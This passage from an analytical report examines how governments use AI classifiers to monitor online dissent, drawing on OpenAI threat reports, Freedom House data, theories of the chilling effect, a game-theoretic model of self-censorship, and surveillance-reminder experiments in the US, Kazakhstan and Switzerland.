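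At least some code for the tool probably existed, because one user asked ChatGPT to debug and modify it. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models, and it couldn't determine whether anyone had used it elsewhere or confirm that any embassy had received a report. The New York Times story *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) says that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool, whereas OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), refers more cautiously to an "apparent surveillance operation".

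The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model that did little better than chance on single Reddit texts in the study by Lee and colleagues. Spotting an announcement of a demonstration is much easier than inferring someone's politics, so the tool could still have worked for its main purpose. But the sales pitch is not evidence that the tool could reliably tell what people thought of the Chinese government.

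OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan six Western platforms, including Reddit and YouTube, for what the user described as extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. These categories would cover much lawful speech. The user didn't run the monitoring on ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any Chinese agency had used the probe.

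A second user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would give early warning when "high-risk" people classed as Uyghur-related travelled. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority whom the Chinese government persecutes. The system would compare transport bookings with police records, so it wouldn't need to analyze anyone's posts. The user asked only for the proposal, and there is no evidence that anybody built the system.

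Other users asked ChatGPT directly about particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked for the names of a Mongolian petition's organisers. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't identify the funders or the organisers. The same requests might succeed today, since Lermen and colleagues have since shown that LLMs can identify many pseudonymous users.

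The February 2026 case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), gives the most detail about how an organisation works. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The user claimed that 300 people worked on these operations in one province and mentioned similar teams in others. The reports described AI as a routine tool for monitoring, profiling and translation. In one of them, the user claimed that the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download.

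OpenAI found public traces of several operations that the user described. For example, the user claimed that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. The user also described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall", and investigators found that unusual phrase in the logo of a site they already knew.

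These matches make the user a more credible source on harassment, which works only if people can see it. They provide less support for the claims about monitoring and profiling, which may leave no public trace. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the Chinese models, and the user gave no figures for how accurately those models classified posts.

According to the status reports, some targets also posted less or stopped altogether. If so, the likely cause was direct intimidation, not just knowing they were being watched. The user said operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn one dissident that their public statements had broken the law. Other targets kept posting, including Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, who was still active on X at the end of November 2025 despite a long campaign against him.

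In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described another group of users seeking help with a monitoring system. They asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" information posted by "key persons", analyse it and send out risk notifications. Chinese police use the term "key persons" for people they already consider a risk. Such a system would start with a list of names and monitor what those people wrote, whereas a search for unknown dissenters would start with posts.

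ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. There is no evidence that anyone built the system. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, although OpenAI couldn't establish which organisation they worked for. They also asked for assessments of the risks to public order from protests, school bullying, petitions to the authorities and traffic enforcement. Those requests are consistent with the tenders, which show officials tracking ordinary grievances as well as organised opposition.

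The same report covers a separate group of accounts, whose users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They ran fake social media personas and tried to harass Teacher Li. The case is further evidence that Chinese authorities use contractors for such work, but these users did not request the monitoring system.

All four reports probably leave out most of the monitoring itself, because agencies can do it with downloaded models. OpenAI therefore mainly catches people who use ChatGPT for related paperwork, such as sales pitches, proposals and progress reports.

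### Russia and its neighbours

Russian agencies have sought automated monitoring since at least 2012, when the government invited bids for research into "social networks intelligence" and "tacit control on the internet". In May 2019, according to Shahbaz and Funk, the authorities published a tender for technology to collect posts about President Vladimir Putin and other topics and analyse their sentiment. The tender shows that the authorities wanted this technology, but a tool that met the requirements could still misread an angry defence of Putin as hostile.

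In 2022, The New York Times reported on nearly 160,000 leaked records from the Bashkortostan office of Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor. Days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, staff there were tabulating the mood of social media comments and noting posts that criticised the government. One report, titled "Presence of Protest Moods", warned that some people had expressed support for demonstrators. The office was plainly looking for dissent, but staff could have done much of this by reading posts themselves.

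In February 2023, Roskomnadzor announced the launch of Oculus, a system that automatically searches images and videos for banned material, including calls to join unauthorised protests. The agency behind it said that Oculus could process more than 200,000 images a day, while a human operator managed about 100. These figures measure only speed, not how many of the flagged images are illegal or how many people the police have pursued as a result.

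Kazakhstan appears to have bought something closer to a dissent classifier. Shahbaz and Funk cite reports from December 2018 that Kazakhstan had paid $4.3 million for a tool to track political discontent on social media, from a company linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. Screenshots showed that the product used deep learning to "detect materials that discredit the state", which is unusually direct evidence of the system's purpose. Kazakh courts had sent people to prison for years over posts that supported a banned opposition party, but no public record connects those cases to the software.

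Governments with smaller budgets can afford such tools too. Semptian, a Chinese company with clients in the Middle East and North Africa, charged $1.5 million to $2.5 million to monitor the online activities of five million people, or 30 to 50 cents per person. Nigeria set aside 2.2 billion naira in 2018 for a "Social Media Mining Suite". Price is a weak barrier, but these sums don't show how well the tools work. Shahbaz and Funk give only one accuracy figure, a general research estimate of 70 to 80% for language software. It predates today's LLMs and doesn't come from any of these governments' systems.

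### Saudi Arabia and Britain

Saudi Arabia's best-documented method of identifying critics relied on people inside Twitter. In 2022, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors also charged a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, alleging that he looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts for the Saudis before leaving the United States. An email address or phone number from Twitter's records could identify the owner of a pseudonymous account far more reliably than an analysis of writing style. The case doesn't establish whether the Saudis used software to choose which accounts to look up.

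Democracies have monitored activists as well. Police in London reportedly monitored nearly 9,000 people from across the political spectrum, many of whom had no criminal background. Shahbaz and Funk report that the police collected posts from Facebook, Twitter and other platforms, applied sentiment analysis and location tracking, and compiled a secret dossier on each campaigner.

The London case is unusual because the number of activists watched is known. We don't know how many of them, if any, the software picked out. The police may have chosen them from membership lists or at demonstrations and used sentiment scores only to add to their files.

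### How Freedom House counts

Freedom House offers the broadest comparison between countries. Its latest report covers June 2025 to May 2026. According to Vesteinsson, internet freedom fell globally for the 16th year in a row, declining in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improving in 8. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) note in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that only 9.1% of internet users live in countries Freedom House rates as free. Freedom House paused its coverage of another 34 countries in this edition, so its totals are hard to compare with those of earlier years.

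Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025) reports that authorities in at least 57 of the 72 countries it covered had arrested or imprisoned people for what they said online about political, social or religious matters. That was a record, and the share of countries rose from 72% (47 of 65) in 2019 to 79%. A country with one such arrest counts the same as a country with thousands. In January 2026, for example, Iran imprisoned around 50,000 people during a wave of protests, including some who had only posted criticism or support for the protesters.

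Each country also gets a score from 0 (least free) to 100. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists 21 questions, on topics from the price of internet access to violence against bloggers. A single question about state surveillance, worth up to 6 points, covers monitoring of public posts, spyware, searches of people's phones and the use of AI for surveillance without proper oversight. A separate question about self-censorship is worth up to 4 points. A government could therefore install a much better classifier with little or no effect on the country's score.

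The scores also depend on the judgement of researchers, who assign points according to written guidelines. Outside experts check some of the results. Until 2024, Freedom House invited at least one researcher or organisation to write about each country and propose its scores. In 2025, budget cuts led it to give most of this work to its own staff. It also reduced the number of specific controls it tracks across countries to six, as *Key Internet Controls 2025* (Freedom House, 2025) explains.

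In 2019, Shahbaz and Funk found that at least 40 of 65 countries had advanced social media monitoring programmes, and that 15 of these had started or expanded theirs in the previous year. This is good evidence that governments wanted the technology and could get it, but it doesn't show how many of the programmes sorted posts by stance, or whether any of them did it well.

### From a post to an arrest

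Officials have many ways to find a post besides monitoring software, so an arrest in a country that uses such software may not have resulted from it. Iran has claimed to have 42,000 volunteers who watch what people say online, and China's Communist Party has recruited thousands of people to report problematic content and accounts. Serbian authorities used Cellebrite equipment to search the phones of journalists and activists after protests in late 2024.

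Officials may also target someone for their connections rather than their opinions. Shahbaz and Funk describe a 2019 case in which Chinese authorities reportedly held and interrogated a Uyghur for three days because a contact on the messaging app WeChat had "checked in" from Mecca. Finding that link would require access to contact lists and locations, but not analysis of either person's opinions.

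Even in a well-known prosecution, it can be unclear how officials found the post. In May 2025, a Saudi court sentenced Ahmed al-Doush, a British citizen, to ten years in prison, later reduced to eight. The reported grounds were a deleted 2018 post about Sudan and his association with an exiled critic. Freedom House does not explain how officials learned of the post. They could have found it through an automated search, an informer, an old screenshot or their interest in the exiled critic.

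The closest link between AI monitoring and an arrest comes from the Chinese user in the February 2026 case. The user's updates, which also made the claims about AI, included an account of officers arresting and interrogating a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. OpenAI doesn't report how the police found the tweet or why they thought she had written it. A classifier might have flagged it, or someone who knew her might have reported her.

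## Theories of why being watched deters speech

A government can silence its critics without arresting them, so people may be censoring themselves even though nobody has traced an arrest to a classifier. Researchers suggest that people may go quiet because they fear punishment, fear standing alone, copy what they think is normal, or gradually get used to posting less. These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who stops speaking and what would make them start again.

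### Fear of punishment

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), the leading legal account, treats the chilling effect as a kind of deterrence. People give up lawful speech because they fear a fine, prison, a lawsuit or the loss of a government benefit. Even people who are confident that the law is on their side may keep quiet, because courts make mistakes and a successful defence still costs money.

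The US Supreme Court had reasoned this way in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), when it rejected an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials prove their factual claims. The Court thought people would withhold even true criticism if they doubted they could prove it in court or feared the expense of trying.

Suppose a vague new law bans posts that "undermine" the Assembly Act. A blogger who is sure her criticism is lawful might still expect a 10% chance of prosecution, and so a 10% chance of having to pay a lawyer, even if she were certain of acquittal. On Schauer's account, vaguer laws, heavier penalties and costlier trials should all deter more speech, and a clear ruling that criticism is lawful should restore much of it.

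The legal scholar Daniel Solove later extended the account to harms outside the courts, such as exposure of private information or being placed on a watch list. This version fits monitoring systems better, because an official who dislikes someone's posts may refuse them a visa without going to court.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) objects that people rarely weigh costs and benefits in this way and often don't know what the law says. Penney cites a review of research on criminal deterrence, which found that deterrence had "modest to negligible" effects. Penney adds that Wikipedia readers seemed to avoid articles related to terrorism after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance, though reading them was legal.

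These objections weaken Schauer's account but don't refute it. Much of the research on deterrence concerns crime, and burglars may think less about the law than newspaper editors do. The Wikipedia readers may also have feared that investigators would misunderstand an innocent interest, and Schauer's theory centers on the fear of mistaken punishment.

### Fear of standing alone

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann thought people mainly feared one another. In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), she argues that most people fear isolation more than being wrong. They watch which opinions are gaining or losing ground around them and in the media. People who think their side is winning speak up, while those who think it is losing go quiet. Their silence makes their side look weaker than it is, which silences more of them.

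If 1,000 people each post once about the Assembly Act and 400 of them oppose it, 40% of the posts are critical. If half the opponents keep quiet, the share of critical posts falls to 25%. If another 100 opponents then conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them and also keep quiet, it falls to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Noelle-Neumann expected people to care more about where opinion is heading than about where it is now, so a minority that expects to win may speak up more than a majority that expects to lose. She found exceptions on two of the twelve topics in her surveys, where minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing as the majority to discuss their views with strangers on a train. She suggested that a long struggle can leave a "hard core" of people who are used to isolation.

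A spiral of silence doesn't require surveillance. A government could start one by hiring people to post supportive comments, as local authorities in China have done. The theory also predicts that critics who know most people agree with them will keep talking even when the police are reading their posts.

### Conformity

Penney's broader explanation is that when people feel threatened and don't know what is safe, they do what they think others would do or expect them to do. They may not notice they are doing it.

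If this is right, surveillance changes what people say as well as how much they say. A nervous civil servant might praise the Assembly Act instead of staying silent, and a stance classifier would count the post as support. The level of opposition the classifier measures could therefore fall even if people's opinions and the number of posts stayed the same.

In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to the book *Chilling Effects*, Penney names four factors that strengthen chilling effects: observation, uncertainty, threats against a particular person, and the power of whoever is watching or threatening. These factors add up, so a letter from the police should silence more people than a general announcement that the police read social media. It won't silence everyone. Paigelynn Gonyea, for example, refused to delete her post about an ICE agent.

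Penney also argues that conformity can make people more extreme if extreme speech is normal in their group. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Silence, flattery and abuse could all count as evidence for it unless researchers establish in advance which norm people are trying to follow.

### Habits formed under constant data collection

In 2020, President Trump suspended the renewal of some temporary work visas. A graduate student wrote on Twitter that they had wanted to comment on the order but decided not to, because they would soon have to renew their own visa. Büchi, Festic and Latzer (2022) use this example to introduce their theory in *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance*. They use "dataveillance" to mean the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online.

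In one theory, a news report or a strangely well-informed advertisement reminds people that somebody is collecting their data. They then think a post is more likely to harm them, so posting seems less attractive and they become less inclined to do it. The effect on any single post may be very small.

Büchi and colleagues expect most people to return almost to normal after a scandal. If a group usually writes 100 candid posts a day, a scandal might cut this to 80 before it recovers to 97. After ten such scandals, the group would write only 70 a day, and people might regard that as normal.

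The gradual decline is the most original part of the theory and the least certain. Büchi and colleagues say they drew it loosely from research on emotional arousal and on learning in neurons, which isn't evidence of how people respond to repeated privacy scandals. People might get used to the news and recover completely, or start using more private channels.

The explanations differ most clearly in what they imply about how speech might recover. A court ruling that protects criticism should help only people who fear punishment, and a poll showing that most people oppose the Assembly Act should help only those who fear their neighbours' disapproval. If people have formed a habit of posting less, neither may have much effect at first. One person can also feel pressure both to post and to stay quiet. Daoust Braun (2026) gives the hypothetical example of Max, whose friends expect him to comment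 on their posts but who sometimes holds back after hearing about data scandals.

### A model of speaking under threat

In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model the fear of punishment mathematically. An authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, chooses its tolerance (how much dissent it allows), its surveillance (how closely it watches) and its severity (how harshly it punishes). Each person has a desired dissent (how critical they would be with nothing to fear) and a boldness (how much they value saying what they think compared with avoiding punishment). Tolerance, surveillance and dissent run from 0 to 1, while severity and boldness can be any positive number.

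Strong dissent attracts attention even when the authority isn't watching closely:

chance of being noticed = surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × dissent expressed

In the model, people who want to express no more dissent than the authority tolerates can say what they want and still comply. Everyone else either self-censors or defies the authority by saying what they want and risking punishment.

Suppose the authority punishes all dissent above its limit equally, with a tolerance of 0.2, a severity of 0.6 and surveillance of 0.5, and everyone has a boldness of 1. A person with a desired dissent of 0.6 could stop at 0.2 and be safe. Speaking freely is worth an extra 0.4 to them, but they would have a 0.8 chance of being noticed, so their expected punishment is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and they hold back. For someone with a desired dissent of 0.9, speaking freely is worth an extra 0.7 and the expected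 punishment is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, so they defy the authority.

Defiance begins at this level of desired dissent:

(boldness × tolerance + surveillance × severity) ÷ (boldness − (1 − surveillance) × severity)

The table shows how the result changes with surveillance and severity.

| Surveillance | Severity | Desired dissent of people who hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.71 |
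| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Everyone above 0.2 |

Raising surveillance from 0.5 to 0.9 silences few additional people, because the authority was already likely to notice anyone that outspoken. A modest increase in severity silences everybody. Allowing less dissent can backfire. In the second row, cutting the authority's tolerance to 0 lowers the point at which defiance begins from 0.71 to 0.43, because holding back then means giving up even mild criticism.

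Daymude and colleagues also examine proportional punishment, which grows with the amount of dissent above the limit. With the numbers in the second and third rows, nobody holds back. Even if the authority were certain to notice, the person with a desired dissent of 0.6 would face a penalty of only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is less than the value they place on speaking freely.

If the authority doubles the severity to 1.2 and surveillance is 0.5, mild critics defy it and fierce critics tone themselves down. People whose desired dissent is about 0.43 or less say everything they want to, and everyone else stops at 0.43 because further criticism would raise both the chance of being noticed and the penalty. At surveillance of 0.9, even the mild critics retreat to 0.2. Under equal punishment, by contrast, the fiercest critics are the ones who defy the authority, because they lose the most by holding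 back and are punished no more than anyone else for speaking.

Daymude and colleagues think this may help explain why low-risk criticism survives under harsh governments. Their example is "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese internet meme about opting out of the culture of overwork.

### An authority that adapts

An authority could silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, watching everything and threatening a severe enough penalty. If people believed the threat, the authority would never have to punish anyone. Few punishments may therefore mean either that people are free to dissent or that they are too afraid to.

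A real government can't know in advance how severe the threat would have to be to suppress dissent. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings, changes one at random in each round, and keeps the change if it doesn't raise the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people and an average boldness of 2, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing almost everybody would have been too great a burden. It then gradually reduced how much dissent it tolerated while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. Outspoken people toned down their dissent a little more each time, and by round 5,000 there was almost none left. In another run, with an average boldness of 8, the authority never found a way to suppress dissent and continued to allow nearly all of it.

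Daymude and colleagues conclude that early defiance can slow an authority down or deter it from adopting harsher policies. Forrest explains in Arizona State University's *When speaking out feels risky* that punishing a whole population at once costs too much. The researchers give the example of China's Green Dam software, which the government postponed after a public backlash in 2009 but later revived in modified form.

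The simulations support a narrower conclusion. Each person's boldness stayed the same throughout a run, so the researchers compared bold populations with timid ones rather than the same people's defiance early and late in a run. Nobody in the model defied the authority to influence its later decisions. The authority also had to spend resources on every punishment and punish everyone it caught, whereas a real government could jail a few well-known critics in the hope of deterring everyone else.

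### Rules, crowds and company

The basic model assumes that people know the authority's settings. Daymude and colleagues show that the same formulas work if people use their own estimates, even wrong ones.

The result is different when people know they are unsure of the limit. Suppose surveillance is 0.9, severity is 0.6, and people think the tolerance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Someone who goes as far as the average, 0.2, has an even chance of being over the limit. People with moderate views do best by retreating to 0.1, the highest level they know is safe. But defiance among the most outspoken now begins at about 0.68 instead of 0.79, because playing safe means giving up more. Penney cites a similar argument from legal scholarship, that people who find the law unknowable may become either too cautious or careless.

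In the model, each person's risk also stays the same however many others speak, but in practice crowds can offer protection. If the police can punish only 1,000 people and 2,000 speak out, each faces a 50% risk. If 100,000 speak out, the risk is 1%. The same people might all speak or all keep quiet, depending on what they expect the others to do.

The model also leaves out what people gain from dissenting alongside others, such as friendship or the hope of winning. The person with a desired dissent of 0.6 held back because the harm from speaking, 0.48, outweighed the benefit, 0.4. If solidarity with other critics added 0.1 to the benefit, they would speak. Fear of isolation could just as easily silence someone who would otherwise have defied the authority, so modest social pressures can matter as much as a large change in surveillance.

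In a preliminary attempt to add social influence, Daymude and colleagues made each person's desired dissent and boldness move towards the average of those around them. This mostly drew the few committed dissidents towards the cautious majority. But averaging can't represent the safety of being in a crowd, or people's surprise at discovering how many others agree with them.

### What classifiers would change

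The model treats dissent and punishment as burdens on the authority, but not surveillance. That assumption was unrealistic when officials had to read every post, but classifiers make it more realistic. They should most affect people whose posts nobody used to read. In the worked example, raising surveillance from 0 to 0.5 silences more people than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

However, police may not be able to punish everyone a classifier identifies. In the earlier example of 100,000 opponents and police with time to question 20,000 people, even a perfect classifier would leave each opponent with only a 20% chance of a visit. Software makes the threat much greater if it also automates punishment, for example by refusing permits or suspending accounts. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, a July 2026 essay, predicts systems that will identify, notify and fine rule-breakers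 at once. In Penney's terms, that would combine constant observation with a personal threat from a powerful institution.

The essay warns that social progress will become impossible, since movements such as those for gay rights and legal marijuana needed a counterculture that could experiment. The danger is real, but "impossible" overstates it, because Penney's own theory is that people conform to the norms of their group, and a counterculture has its own norms.

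Classifiers also make the rules less clear. People can read a law, and lawyers can argue about it, but the public can't see where a classifier draws the line between a complaint and hostility. The line may move when the operator changes the model or rewords its instructions. This uncertainty could make moderate people more cautious while doing little to restrain the fiercest critics.

In the model, a single number represents both how strongly people dissent and how easily the authority notices, so they can avoid notice only by dissenting less. Real critics can also use irony or allusion, which are harder for classifiers to interpret. They might then express just as much dissent, though fewer readers would understand it.

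Finally, classifiers can search old posts. In the model, people face punishment only under the rules in force when they speak, but a new government can choose a new target and search ten years of archives for it. In a comment reported in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney says that fear of a permanent digital profile can have a "profound chill" on how people live. Someone who trusts today's government may keep quiet because they don't know who will govern next. People with a long record of criticism could instead keep speaking, since they gain little by stopping if their old posts are already enough to condemn them.

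### When punishment falls on the innocent

The authority in the model never punishes anyone who stays within its limit, but a real system would wrongly flag some people who had kept quiet about the government. The incentive to comply depends on how much safer silence is than speech:

added cost of speaking = (chance of punishment if you speak − chance if you keep quiet) × severity

The person with a desired dissent of 0.6 again gains 0.4 by speaking freely. If they speak, they have an 80% chance of a punishment with severity 0.6. If silence is completely safe, speaking adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to their expected punishment. This is more than they gain, so they hold back. If the authority also punishes 20% of the people who keep quiet, speaking adds only (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36, and they do better to speak. Punishing quiet people therefore weakens the deterrent, even though speaking is as risky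 as before and keeping quiet now carries a 20% risk of punishment.

The result is the same if the random punishments are added to the correct ones. The speaker's risk rises to 84%, but speaking still adds only 0.38 to the expected punishment. If the authority punished everyone at the same rate, silence would offer no protection. When a classifier makes most of its mistakes about one dialect or ethnic group, members of that group face the highest risk of punishment and reduce it the least by keeping quiet.

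This argument depends on people recognising the mistakes as mistakes. If the police question a neighbour over a harmless joke, others may assume the neighbour did something worse, or that the authorities no longer tolerate jokes. Either belief makes silence look safer than it is. Frightened people may also comply without weighing the risks.

People can also stop posting altogether. A classifier can wrongly flag a harmless post but can't flag someone who posts nothing, so its errors make harmless posting less attractive relative to both criticism and silence. Cautious people would leave and committed critics would stay, so the total number of posts could fall while the share that criticise the government rises.

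## Experiments on speaking under surveillance

Activists probably suspect surveillance more often than other people do, and they also post more about politics. A survey could therefore find that people who feel watched speak more, even if feeling watched makes each of them speak less. Experiments avoid this problem by letting chance decide who gets a reminder of surveillance. The people who get it should then resemble the people who don't, on average, in their politics, their courage and everything else. The effect of the reminder is a simple difference:

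effect = average outcome with the reminder − average outcome without it

Chance can still put more talkative people in one group, so researchers also report a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if they repeated the experiment. The range within about two standard errors of the estimate is a 95% confidence interval. If that range includes zero, researchers can't rule out that the reminder had no effect.

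### A reminder about the NSA

Stoycheff (2016) ran one of the first experiments on whether online surveillance silences people. In January 2015, 255 American adults took an online survey, and 121 of them, chosen at random, saw a message three times. It said that the researchers would try to keep their answers confidential, but that the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, monitored citizens' online activities. Everyone then saw a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post on the subject.

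On average, the reminder had no detectable effect on people's willingness to speak or on how much they held back when they felt outnumbered. Stoycheff found a pattern only after accounting for whether people thought surveillance was justified, for instance because it kept the country safe or because they had nothing to hide. Among people who had seen the reminder and accepted surveillance, those who thought most Americans disagreed with them about the air strikes were less willing to speak.

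Fear of punishment doesn't easily explain this, because people who trust the watchers should worry least. Stoycheff's explanation is that people who accept surveillance also tend to go along with what they think is the accepted view, which is closer to the theories of isolation and conformity.

The sample was too small to show whether the reminder made people less willing to speak. Willingness to speak averaged 4.8 and varied widely, so a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. A half-point drop in everyone's willingness after the reminder could have gone undetected. The pattern that did appear depends on an even smaller group, about 30 people if half of those who saw the reminder accepted surveillance and half of those felt outnumbered.

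Stoycheff also randomly assigned only who saw the reminder, not what participants believed about surveillance and the majority. Something else about those who accept surveillance, such as deference to authority, could therefore explain why they held back. Stoycheff asked about both beliefs after showing the reminder, and the reminder could have changed the answers.

In a follow-up published in 2023, Stoycheff used a less conspicuous reminder of surveillance. The 540 American participants saw a website's privacy policy that mentioned either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation, which removes posts. Both policies provoked negative feelings, but only the one mentioning cookies made people less willing to express political views. Adding a national security justification eased some of their fear but did not make them more willing to speak, which suggests that fear isn't the whole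 explanation.

### Declining to answer in Kazakhstan

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested a reminder of surveillance on a much larger sample, in a country where critics face greater danger. A polling organisation surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the authorities crushed mass protests, killing hundreds of people and arresting thousands. One group read that the government could access information about their online activity. Another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential, and a control group read only the standard instructions.

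Participants then said whether four things were justified, or chose "prefer not to answer", which Karpa treats as self-censorship. Three of the questions were politically sensitive. The fourth asked about working more than 50 hours a week. The reminder had no effect on responses to that question, so it didn't simply make people reluctant to answer questions. The table shows the results for the sensitive questions, with changes in percentage points.

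| Question | Declined to answer in the control group | Change in "justified" after the reminder | Change in "not justified" | Change in declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in protests for political change | 28.6% | −2.5 | −1.4 | +4.0 |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | −0.4 | −2.1 | +2.5 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | +0.9 | −4.2 | +3.2 |

On average, the reminder raised the share who declined to answer by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. (The paper's main table gives the effect as 0.003, apparently a misprint for 0.033.) The confidence interval is about 1.5 to 5.1 points, but the true uncertainty is probably greater, because the standard error is about what one would get by treating all 15,075 answers as independent. Each person gave three answers, and someone who declines one sensitive question is likely to decline the others.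 In the extreme case, where everybody answered either all three or none, the standard error would be about 1.6 and the interval roughly 0.2 to 6.4 points.

Most of the effect came from the question about protests. Analyzed separately, the change was only marginally significant for the question about the invasion and not statistically significant for the one about sanctions. The answers about the invasion still suggest that the reminder mainly discouraged its critics from giving an opinion. Among those who gave an opinion, 63% of the control group called the invasion unjustified, compared with 60% of the group that received the reminder. A government that measured opinion after such a reminder would slightly underestimate opposition.

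The reminder raised the share of people declining to answer by 6.1 percentage points among those who followed at least some foreign media, and by 0.9 points among everyone else. In a summary of the study, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa concludes that the best-informed people say the least. Karpa argues that this is because people with more sources of information know better which opinions are dangerous.

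The results don't support that conclusion. Without a reminder, people who followed foreign media were about 14 points less likely to decline a question than similar people who didn't. The reminder affected them more, but they were still about 9 points less likely to decline after it. Karpa's paper also acknowledges that other people may already have been so guarded that a reminder could hardly make them more so. Following foreign media is also a loose measure of being informed, because the category included Russian channels, only about a third of which were openly oppositional. Higher education, another possible measure, made no significant difference to the reminder's effect.

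Promising participants encryption changed the share who declined to answer by only 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9. Karpa suggests that people may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or that they didn't believe the promise, since the government had a record of intercepting encrypted traffic. Karpa also writes that privacy technology is no solution to growing surveillance. That claim is too strong, because participants only read a sentence about encryption. People who choose an encrypted app and learn to trust it might behave differently.

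The experiment measured whether people answered a survey, not whether they posted anything. The effect on posting could be smaller, because someone who stops posting gives up an audience, while declining a survey question takes one click and disappoints nobody. It could also be larger, because a post is public and carries the writer's name or username, which may make it more dangerous. Answering the survey did carry some real risk, though, because the researchers paid participants through their phone numbers, and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an identity document.

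### Six weeks of news stories

An experiment that reminds people of surveillance only once can't show what happens when they keep hearing about it. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users for six weeks. They call this a framed field experiment, meaning that people carried out structured tasks in their everyday surroundings rather than in a laboratory.

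Participants received 19 prompts on their phone or computer, one every three days. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention the collection of personal data. For example, one control article reported on new abortion bans in American states. The corresponding surveillance article was about women who deleted period-tracking apps for fear that someone could use their data in connection with a ban. Participants thought the study was about how people read news online.

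After each article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on its subject online. Everyone saw both kinds of article, so Festic and colleagues could compare each person's answers with their own at other times. Comfort was 0.17 points lower after a surveillance article (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21), as if one person in six had chosen an answer one point lower.

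The other two outcomes were closer to actual behaviour. The researchers asked participants to search for information on the subject and paste in a link, and sometimes to answer a personal question, such as whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination. Surveillance articles lowered the odds of feeling comfortable with the search by 13% and the odds of answering the personal question by 23%. Both results were statistically significant.

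It is less clear that the feeling of being watched caused all of this. The surveillance articles raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a 5-point scale, about a quarter of the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. The two scales measure different things, but the gap suggests that the articles also affected people in other ways. Besides mentioning data, an article about women deleting health apps may make the topic itself seem more private than an article about abortion law does. The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics because the surveillance articles on them had not increased the feeling of being watched.

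The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles were somewhat less comfortable searching for information, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal details. This comparison between people had little chance of detecting a difference, because most participants received between 11 and 15 surveillance articles. Comfort with sharing opinions was an estimated 0.42 points lower for people who received only surveillance articles than for people who received none. That is larger than the effect within individuals, but the confidence interval runs from a drop of about 0.9 to a rise of about 0.1, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out an effect that builds up.

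Participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.2 points between the first prompt and the last, which more than offset the effect of one article. This fits poorly with the theory that repeated reminders gradually make people less willing to speak. Participants may have got used to the study, but their comfort with answering personal questions fell over the same period.

The researchers estimate that the effect on sharing opinions ranged from a drop of about 0.5 points for some people to a rise of about 0.17 for others. A few people may become more willing to speak because they resent being watched. Women were less comfortable than men by 0.36 points whichever article they read, a gap about twice the size of the surveillance articles' effect. The articles did not affect women's and men's comfort with sharing opinions differently.

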